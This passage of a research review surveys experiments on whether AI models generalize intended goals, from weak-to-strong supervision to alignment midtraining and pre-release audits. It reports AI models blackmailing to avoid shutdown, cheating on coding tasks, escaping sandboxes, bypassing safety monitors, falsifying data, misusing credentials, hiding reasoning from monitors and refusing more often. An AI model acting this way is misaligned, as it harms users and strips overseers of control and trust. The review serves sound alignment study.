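where CE, the cross-entropy, measures the mismatch between two predictions. The first part pulls the student toward the supervisor's label and the second toward its own current opinion. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. The method relies on that opinion being good, and it made little difference or did harm when the student was not much stronger than its supervisor.

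In a few cases, students trained this way agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had learned from. These are the study's clearest cases of correct goal generalization, because the students fitted the intended goal better than the proxy their training data favored. The designers had helped, though, by choosing a loss that let a student keep its own answer when it conflicted with the supervisor's label.

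A student can also ignore random errors in its labels, but it tends to learn errors that follow an easily fitted pattern. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues trained small classifiers on features taken from inside a language model. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels.

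A student could share a supervisor's mistake without having copied it. *CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models of the same family make. For the 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rankings of these kinds by frequency had a correlation of 0.79, and 7 of the 10 most common kinds were the same. These figures concern types of mistake, so they don't show that both models fail on the same questions.

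### Correct labels for easy items only

People can often label easy questions reliably even when they can't label hard ones. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a model on the easy questions and testing it on the hard ones. The goal "say what the supervisor would say" also fits these labels, but the hard test usually doesn't include a supervisor's wrong answers to compare with the model's answers. Most of these studies are therefore only held-out tests, and a low score may just be a capability failure.

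Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy items with models trained on hard ones, using science, mathematics and trivia questions. They measured the *supervision gap recovered*:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are the strong model's accuracies on hard items after training on easy items, after training on hard items, and without any training examples. The last is the baseline, so the measure would show if training on easy items made the model worse, as happened with the chess students. In the main experiments, the researchers gave Llama-2-70B eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, and easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

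The result weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap on college science and mathematics questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples could still be the better choice when hard ones are difficult to label. In one test, training on easy questions with 10% wrong labels gave better results on college questions than training on college questions with 20% wrong labels.

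Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. They provided solutions only for levels 1 to 3 and tested on all five. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the easy levels solved 32.2% of the test problems, compared with 35.4% for one fine-tuned on all five levels.

They then trained a reward model on the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, reasoning that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They used it to weight votes among many attempted solutions, which improved on plain majority voting by a larger margin on hard problems. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on problems of all levels, with the reward model alone scoring solutions to the hard ones. The trained model's overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to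 34.0%, above the 31.4% of a model fine-tuned on solutions from every level.

Most of that gain came from easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, accuracy rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of roughly 260. The experiment shows that a judge trained on easy work remains useful on harder work, but it gives only slight evidence that reinforcement learning with such a judge improves a model's own solutions to hard problems.

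Burns and colleagues had a less favorable result in chess. They fine-tuned models on puzzles that people find easy and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

### Replications, failures and extensions

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "hard". They used results from thousands of language models on six datasets and estimated each question's difficulty from which models had answered it correctly. In their formula, model $j$ with ability $\theta_j$ answers question $i$ of difficulty $\beta_i$ correctly with probability

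$$P(r_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

They divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. Neither easy nor hard data gave consistent gains across all ten levels.

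A question's difficulty for people was a poor predictor of its difficulty for models. The number of steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. Some of the hard questions in Hase and colleagues' tests may therefore not have been very hard for the model. This can explain only part of the difference, because they found that accuracy did fall on the questions people find hard, and they obtained similar results with a model-based measure of difficulty. Human difficulty is also the relevant kind for supervision by people, because it determines which labels people can supply.

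Two studies suggest that the training method and the mix of data both matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple problems improved performance on complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture.

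Stating the goal in the prompt can matter too. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find violations of simple coding rules, with each rule written in the prompt, and tested it on rules whose violations are harder to detect. When the researchers trained on the same 50,000 examples but replaced every rule with a general request to find problems, the model scored 0% on the hard test. The scoring was strict about the kind of violation reported, which may partly explain this score.

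Weak-to-strong training has also worked outside question answering. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students trained on a weak model's records of interactive tasks consistently outperformed the weak model. When the researchers searched those records for the best sequences of steps, one student also outperformed a model trained on expert examples.

The largest reported improvement came from Anthropic in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter student in judging which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then proposed and tested their own methods, and reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work.

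That figure needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct labels, which a supervisor without those labels could not provide. Wen and colleagues also caught them exploiting this access, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried a third highly ranked method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

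Researchers have reproduced the basic effect with several kinds of model and task, but how much of the gap a student recovers depends heavily on the task and the method. Nearly complete recovery on one pair of small models has not yet led to a measurable gain at production scale.

### What the student knew before training

One objection is that these students already had the right answers from pretraining, so the weak or easy labels taught them very little. Burns and colleagues largely agree, arguing that the supervisor only has to bring out what the student already knows. They note that the pretraining text very probably contained simple science questions like those in one of their datasets. Their largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning.

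Hase and colleagues likewise don't claim to have taught their models new skills, and they could not rule out that the models had memorized some test questions. But they found that results varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the answer format stayed the same, so learning the format alone does not explain the gains.

As with instruction tuning, a test of the student's goal is still valid if the student already knows the answers. But pretraining may have made it unusually easy for the students to favor the right answer over the supervisor's. They were trained on a great deal of text in which people answer questions correctly, and had no comparable practice in predicting a small model's mistakes. A future system with human supervisors would have had plenty of practice in predicting what people say, and might never have seen the better-than-human answers its developers wanted.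 Burns and colleagues identify both differences and warn that their results may be too optimistic as a result.

The researchers used image models to show that a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen correct classifications in pretraining. The students' features came from DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, which is 41.5% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to the 74.9% that a student reached when trained on correct labels.

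For the other difference, they made imitation as easy as possible by adding to every language question a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 even with the confidence term.

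## Experiments on whether trained good conduct carries over to new situations

Every item in the weak-to-strong experiments had a right answer that researchers could check. Developers also want their models to be honest, accept correction and stay within their authority in far more situations than a training set can include. In 2026, several teams trained language models on one kind of good conduct and tested them on another. The intended goal was broad, such as acting honestly under pressure. A model could score nearly as well in training by pursuing a narrower proxy, such as admitting uncertainty in medical conversations or turning down one familiar kind of temptation.

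Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model that has learned a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful advice or behaving deceptively in unrelated conversations. They called this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and that training on one bad habit brings out a character who has others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues investigated whether good habits can spread in the same way.

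### Rewarding good traits in 5% of training

The OpenAI team used a language model to write conversations, each combining one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and attention to possible harm, and the domains range from medicine and law to creative writing. In one engineering example, a user has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants the status lights on a fleet of 620 robots to look brighter. Brightening them requires new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply. In this case they favored the least risky plan that would work, such as updating only a few charging robots and keeping a way to undo the change.

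Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The baseline trained on a standard mixture of tasks. For the other copy, the trait conversations replaced 5% of that mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the trait-trained model averaged 0.607.

To test whether the improvement went further, the researchers ran both models on 53 evaluations built independently of the trait conversations. These cover deception, health advice, safety and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

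Scores on three of the other nine evaluations got significantly worse, and the remaining six showed no difference distinguishable from chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't identify the nine, so readers can't tell whether the declines have a common cause, such as too much caution.

A narrower experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers repeated the training with only health conversations, again as 5% of the mixture, and tested the model on other topics. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant decline. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better.

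| Test outside health | Baseline | After health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment-related questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The coding tasks come closest to a distinguishing test because making the checks pass and doing the task honestly require different behavior. The tasks are impossible to complete as specified, so a model that passes the automatic checks must have cheated. Health conversations contain no practice at either behavior. But a score of 0.400 is far from reliable honesty. In a separate analysis of the model trained on all 12 domains, the rate of misbehavior on impossible coding tasks was about the same with trait training (47.3%) as without it (49.7%).

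The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use criteria written by physicians.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether exposure to the difficult situations in the training conversations, rather than the reward for good traits, had caused the gains. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. It made no significant gain on any of 10 representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on 7.

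Refusals are harder to rule out as a cause, because many of the tests give the model an opportunity to do something harmful. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. The researchers therefore compared the models only on items that neither had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average.

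However, seven of those 20 evaluations test the trained traits directly, using the same kind of conversation as in training. Without them, the average gain drops to about 0.06. On three of the four tests of deception and scheming, the gain is close to zero, ranging from −0.003 to 0.011, and refusals may account for much of the improvement on those three. On the impossible coding tasks, the model improved by 0.218, and none of that gain came from refusals.

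### Holding up against harmful instructions and training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good conduct would last when someone tried to undo it. They placed instructions before a conversation telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser, then scored it on five health and mental-health evaluations. The trait-trained model was harder to steer toward harm. Its score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model still followed instructions, since both models improved by about 0.09 when the instructions asked for careful, helpful advice instead.

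In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which can produce emergent misalignment. On the alignment-related questions, the score of a model without trait training fell by 0.46, compared with 0.07 for the trait-trained model. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their scores fell by 0.35 and 0.31 respectively. The fine-tuning therefore made both models worse at medical conversations, but the damage spread less in the trait-trained one. However, the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

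### Near-copies of a test and advice to users

Developers can also train a model directly on the situation where it misbehaved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared this with training on less similar material. The work followed earlier tests in which Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model handles email for an organization that is about to shut it down, and finds messages showing that the person responsible is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In two other tests, it has an opportunity to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

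Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios with similar temptations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted them. Training on these near-copies of the test scenarios reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, using added instructions that urged the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. Both datasets showed correct actions, so the explanations probably caused the improvement. Comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results.

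The least similar dataset was also the most efficient. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Near-copies showing the right action | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
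| More near-copies with better reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice data reduced misconduct to zero, but their later comparisons imply a rate of about 1%.

The advice data worked well only because of how the researchers wrote the answers. Claude drafted a reply, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the reply to match. Without the rewriting step, training on the advice left misconduct at 19%, close to where it had started, so the advice setting, though useful, was not enough on its own to teach the intended goal.

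Outside the three tests, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behavior in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Training on near-copies didn't reduce misconduct in these wider audits. A model could do well on near-copies by learning to spot one kind of bait, but that rule would be of little use elsewhere, such as in advising a user about a copyright dispute. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from that training.

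More varied training data helped even when the task stayed the same. The researchers took training conversations with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and varied the opening instructions more. Conduct in the three tests improved slightly faster when the reinforcement learning mixture included these conversations. Most of Claude 4's safety training had been conversations without tools, which may explain why good conduct in chat had not carried over to situations where the model could act.

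### Documents that explain the intended conduct

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that, when safety training did not cover a situation, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of which came from science fiction. One sign was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage test when the AI system in the scenario was not called Claude.

They therefore trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, before tuning it on ordinary chat. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not describe blackmail or the other test situations. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at avoiding harm. After this training, however, a model could learn about Claude's character without fully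 adopting it, giving one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it believes itself.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. They wrote two *model specs*, which are developers' descriptions of how a model should behave, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents discussing each one. The first spec explained certain cheese preferences as part of a wider preference for affordable things, and the second explained them as part of a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those cheese preferences, for example liking cream cheese more than Brie.

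The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, just as the original CoinRun levels fit both "go to the coin" and "go right", but the models generalized differently. The model that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but had not been trained on the cheese preferences showed the values less strongly, so the documents and the examples each contributed.

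This well-controlled experiment shows how designers can resolve an ambiguity in their training data. The documents resolved it by giving the reason behind the examples, whereas adding randomly placed coins to CoinRun provided counterexamples. However, the documents discussed the value openly, so the models did not have to work it out from the cheese conversations.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, including how fear of being shut down could distort a model's judgment. They trained models on documents about the spec, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. The test was a longer task in which the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can cause harm to prevent this. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations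 that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

The shift from short conversations to a task with tools makes this a good held-out test. The subject was less new, since the spec specifically addressed the temptation to avoid being replaced. The order of training also differed from the cheese experiment. These models were instruction-tuned before they read the documents, according to a reply in the discussion under *Model Spec Midtraining* that appears to come from one of the researchers.

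Li and colleagues also compared three specs that shared the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, about as long as the second, divided them into more detailed rules. Both the explanations and the detailed rules improved conduct on the agentic tests, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

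### An attempt with Gemini

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of both Anthropic studies to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini that had them, and then fine-tuned it on chat conversations showing the traits. Most of these conversations gave advice on difficult questions. The tests involved emails and other tools, conversations in which an adversary increased the pressure over five turns, and a role-play with the model as therapist to a client with delusions.

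Fine-tuning on the conversations improved conduct in all the tests, though only mildly in some. The documents helped in most, and often added to the effect of the conversations. These results are a useful check on the method by a second developer. However, the researchers spent weeks without any positive results from midtraining, and the early models could often recall the desired traits without showing them in conversation.

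One of their failures shows how a proxy can develop from good examples. To teach the model when to take the initiative, they generated conversations in which a user's request was unclear and the assistant asked for clarification. Each reply was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 was. The data rarely included situations where asking would be wrong, so "ask for clarification" was a simpler rule that fitted almost every example. The researchers now use a language model to look for patterns that occur too often in the data as a whole.

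The researchers also had to check that a model was behaving well and not simply unable to act, because some early versions had lost the ability to use tools. Losing a capability usually makes an agent look worse, but in a test where the harmful act requires a tool, a model that can't use the tool looks the same as one that chooses not to.

### Documents about AI systems that choose well

The documents in these studies described the conduct of a particular assistant, often with reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI systems in general has a similar effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which let them control the text about AI in the training data. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Two of the models were also trained on about 1% more text, made up of synthetic papers, news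 articles and stories in which AI systems faced a dilemma and chose either well or badly.

The tests were multiple-choice questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action would always help the AI system get something useful, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The researchers generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 questions and held out another 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

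| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had an equally strong effect in the second column of results, which matters more for generalization. The documents about misaligned AI had no effect on the questions in that column, possibly because ordinary text already contains plenty of similar material.

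The effect persisted after the researchers gave all the models the same substantial fine-tuning, which included examples of safe responses. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These questions are an easy test of conduct, though, because the model only chooses between two described actions and doesn't have to notice the temptation on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, so even the questions without matching documents may have had much in common with the training material.

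### The negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak and colleagues, March 2026) used documents from the same collection to train a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

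On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the models in that study. The gap was smaller still on questions without matching documents.

In the chat tests, the difference between training on aligned and misaligned documents mostly disappeared. These tests included real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception, requests involving the removal of safety checks, and a blackmail scenario. Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. Training on aligned documents gave better results than training on misaligned ones in the blackmail scenario, but worse results on a test of concern for human well-being.

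The agentic tests, in which the model could break rules in secret or cheat on impossible coding tasks, showed no overall benefit from the documents. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

Training on documents about AI systems that behaved badly had apparently improved conduct in chat. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AI behavior may make questions of alignment more prominent in the network, which could help the model learn good conduct in later training. Tice and colleagues report a similar result. Before fine-tuning, their model trained on misaligned documents chose the misaligned action more often than the one trained on ordinary text, but after fine-tuning it did so less often. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some of the benefit of aligned documents may also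 come from their subject rather than the good example they set.

### Why the document experiments disagree

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI found an effect in the same direction on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but it did not extend to tests that Tice and colleagues had not reported. It is harder to explain why documents helped in the agentic tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

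The amount of text is one possible explanation. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI used only about 340 million and acknowledges that this may have been too little. But Li and colleagues got large improvements with 41 million tokens, so amount can't be the whole explanation. Timing doesn't seem decisive either, since Tice and colleagues report that adding documents only in the final tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

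Later training is a more likely cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested how well a value learned from documents lasts, in a much smaller experiment. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, although that model had seen far fewer relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

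| Study | What the documents contained | Training afterwards | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec for the model's conduct | Conversations that follow the spec | Large in agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AI | Chat, then reinforcement learning against harm | Large in agentic tests, and lasting |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing desirable traits | Conversations showing the same traits | Helpful in most tests |
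| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing well in dilemmas | General fine-tuning with safety examples | Large on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning tasks without safety training | None overall in agentic tests |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI assistants linked with compassion | Unrelated instruction tuning | Large at first, then lost |

In four of these studies, at least some of the later training reinforced the conduct described in the documents, and the benefit lasted. In the other two, the later training was about something else, and the effect faded. This suggests that documents work best when later examples give the model practice in the same conduct. Li and colleagues found the same when they tested the documents and the fine-tuning separately. Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiment fits less neatly, because only generic chat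 data followed the documents, though the amount was fairly small.

The content of the documents may also matter. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what various fictional AI systems chose to do. The documents that worked in agentic tests often described a named assistant and explained its values, and a later stage of training was meant to connect that description with the model. A model trained on the fictional kind could learn that AI systems in stories usually behave well without applying this to its own actions. None of the teams varied the documents, the later training and the tests one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

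Good conduct can carry over to new situations without training on synthetic documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in their summary that they did no such training before reinforcement learning. They rewarded the desired conduct directly, while the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's midtraining study rewarded only success at reasoning tasks.

### Who ran the tests, and whether models recognize them

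Most of these results come from companies testing their own methods, often with internal evaluations that outsiders can't run. The developers have an interest in showing that their training works, although they also publish negative results, as OpenAI did. Tice and colleagues and Brazilek and Tidmarsh worked outside the large developers. Li and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, used openly available models and released their code, so their experiments are easier to repeat.

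Some tests have also become too easy to separate good methods from better ones. On Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues found that, with enough examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning did as well alone as it did combined with documents. Both approaches came close to zero misconduct, so the documents may have stopped helping, or misconduct may have been too low for the test to show a difference. In the OpenAI trait study, the model scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of emotional reliance, but it also refused 40% of the test's requests, compared with 7% for the baseline.

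A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Behaving well in apparent tests is then another proxy, and most of these evaluations can't separate it from the intended goal. Kutasov and colleagues could at least rule out that their models recognized the blackmail scenarios from pretraining, because Anthropic published the scenarios after pretraining had finished. The models might still have noticed that the situations were artificial.

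Jagadeesh and colleagues ran 16 evaluations that used data from real users. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them, a similar proportion to the full set, but the average improvement was 3.6 percentage points instead of 9.1. The smaller gain may mean that some of the improvement depended on the model recognizing a test, or that ordinary conversations leave less to improve.

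## What tests before release and use in the world show

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled a model's training, or at least knew what it had left out. Developers also test finished models before release, and people then use them for work that no researcher designed. This testing and use cover a much greater variety of situations than an experiment can. However, nobody trains a second copy of the model for comparison, and often nobody has named a proxy goal that the results could rule out.

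### When finishing the task means breaking a rule

An agent's users usually want it to complete a task within certain limits. "Complete the task by any available means" is an obvious proxy for that goal, because both call for the same behavior whenever no limit stands in the way. Some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model and its safety tests, distinguish between the two goals. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows of the table show results at the highest reasoning setting.

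| Situation | Unwanted behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor has blocked a command | Retrying or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets a warning or is denied access | Working around it | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise is extremely hard | Attacking a planted shortcut outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
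| Office software offers chances for costly mistakes | Unauthorized purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training. It did not train Astra on planted shortcuts like those in the hacking exercise, but it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The hacking result is therefore evidence that this training carried over to a new kind of opportunity to cheat.

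Astra showed restraint even though it probably could have exploited the shortcut. According to OpenAI, the shortcut was about as difficult as some of the easier problems in the same benchmark, and the less capable Sol attacked it in more than half of the runs. Astra also had plenty of reason to try the shortcut, because it solved the assigned hacking problem only 1.3% of the time.

Anthropic has run a similar test on a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for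 Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so in 3.3% of scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that the model had the best results to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. These comparisons show improvement, but not how often the model behaves as intended.

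The model's improvement in staying within its own limits did not extend to refusing to help users do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Replaying 54,218 real tasks

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, to better estimate how often situations that encourage misbehavior arise in ordinary work, which tests designed to create those situations don't show. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Sol and Astra each generate a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses, so no real systems were at risk.

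A monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misaligned behavior. Level 3 means behavior a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. Lower levels include overstating confidence or success.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
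| No flag | about 80.4% | about 86.3% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the first row as roughly half as many higher-severity flags. Most of Astra's work raised no flag, but the exceptions look like cases where it pursued the proxy. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used another service's secret key to read messages without asking. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked an update the user had requested. OpenAI thinks such behavior generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

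Because these situations came from real work, the replay is more informative about everyday conduct than tests designed to tempt the model to misbehave. But the work came from employees of an AI company, and OpenAI warns that outside use differs. The replay was also an imperfect imitation. When a language model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the two apart.

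The monitor relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so flags may have dropped partly because misconduct was harder to detect. This is a smaller concern for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognize them from the actions alone.

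### What outside evaluators found

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a favorable result, but they don't always test a model's goals. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before release to see how much it could speed up AI research. METR says this work did not assess the model's alignment.

Two other groups tested Astra's conduct, and OpenAI included their findings in its system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

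The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. AISI also found that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did.

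This complicates the result with the planted shortcuts. Both tests gave Astra a very hard security problem and a way to cheat outside the task. Astra never cheated in OpenAI's test but sometimes did in AISI's. Good conduct in one distinguishing test may not carry over even to a fairly similar one, and a model that improves on average may get worse in particular situations.

In a group of runs selected as more likely to go wrong, Astra's chain of thought always addressed what was within the scope of the exercise, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

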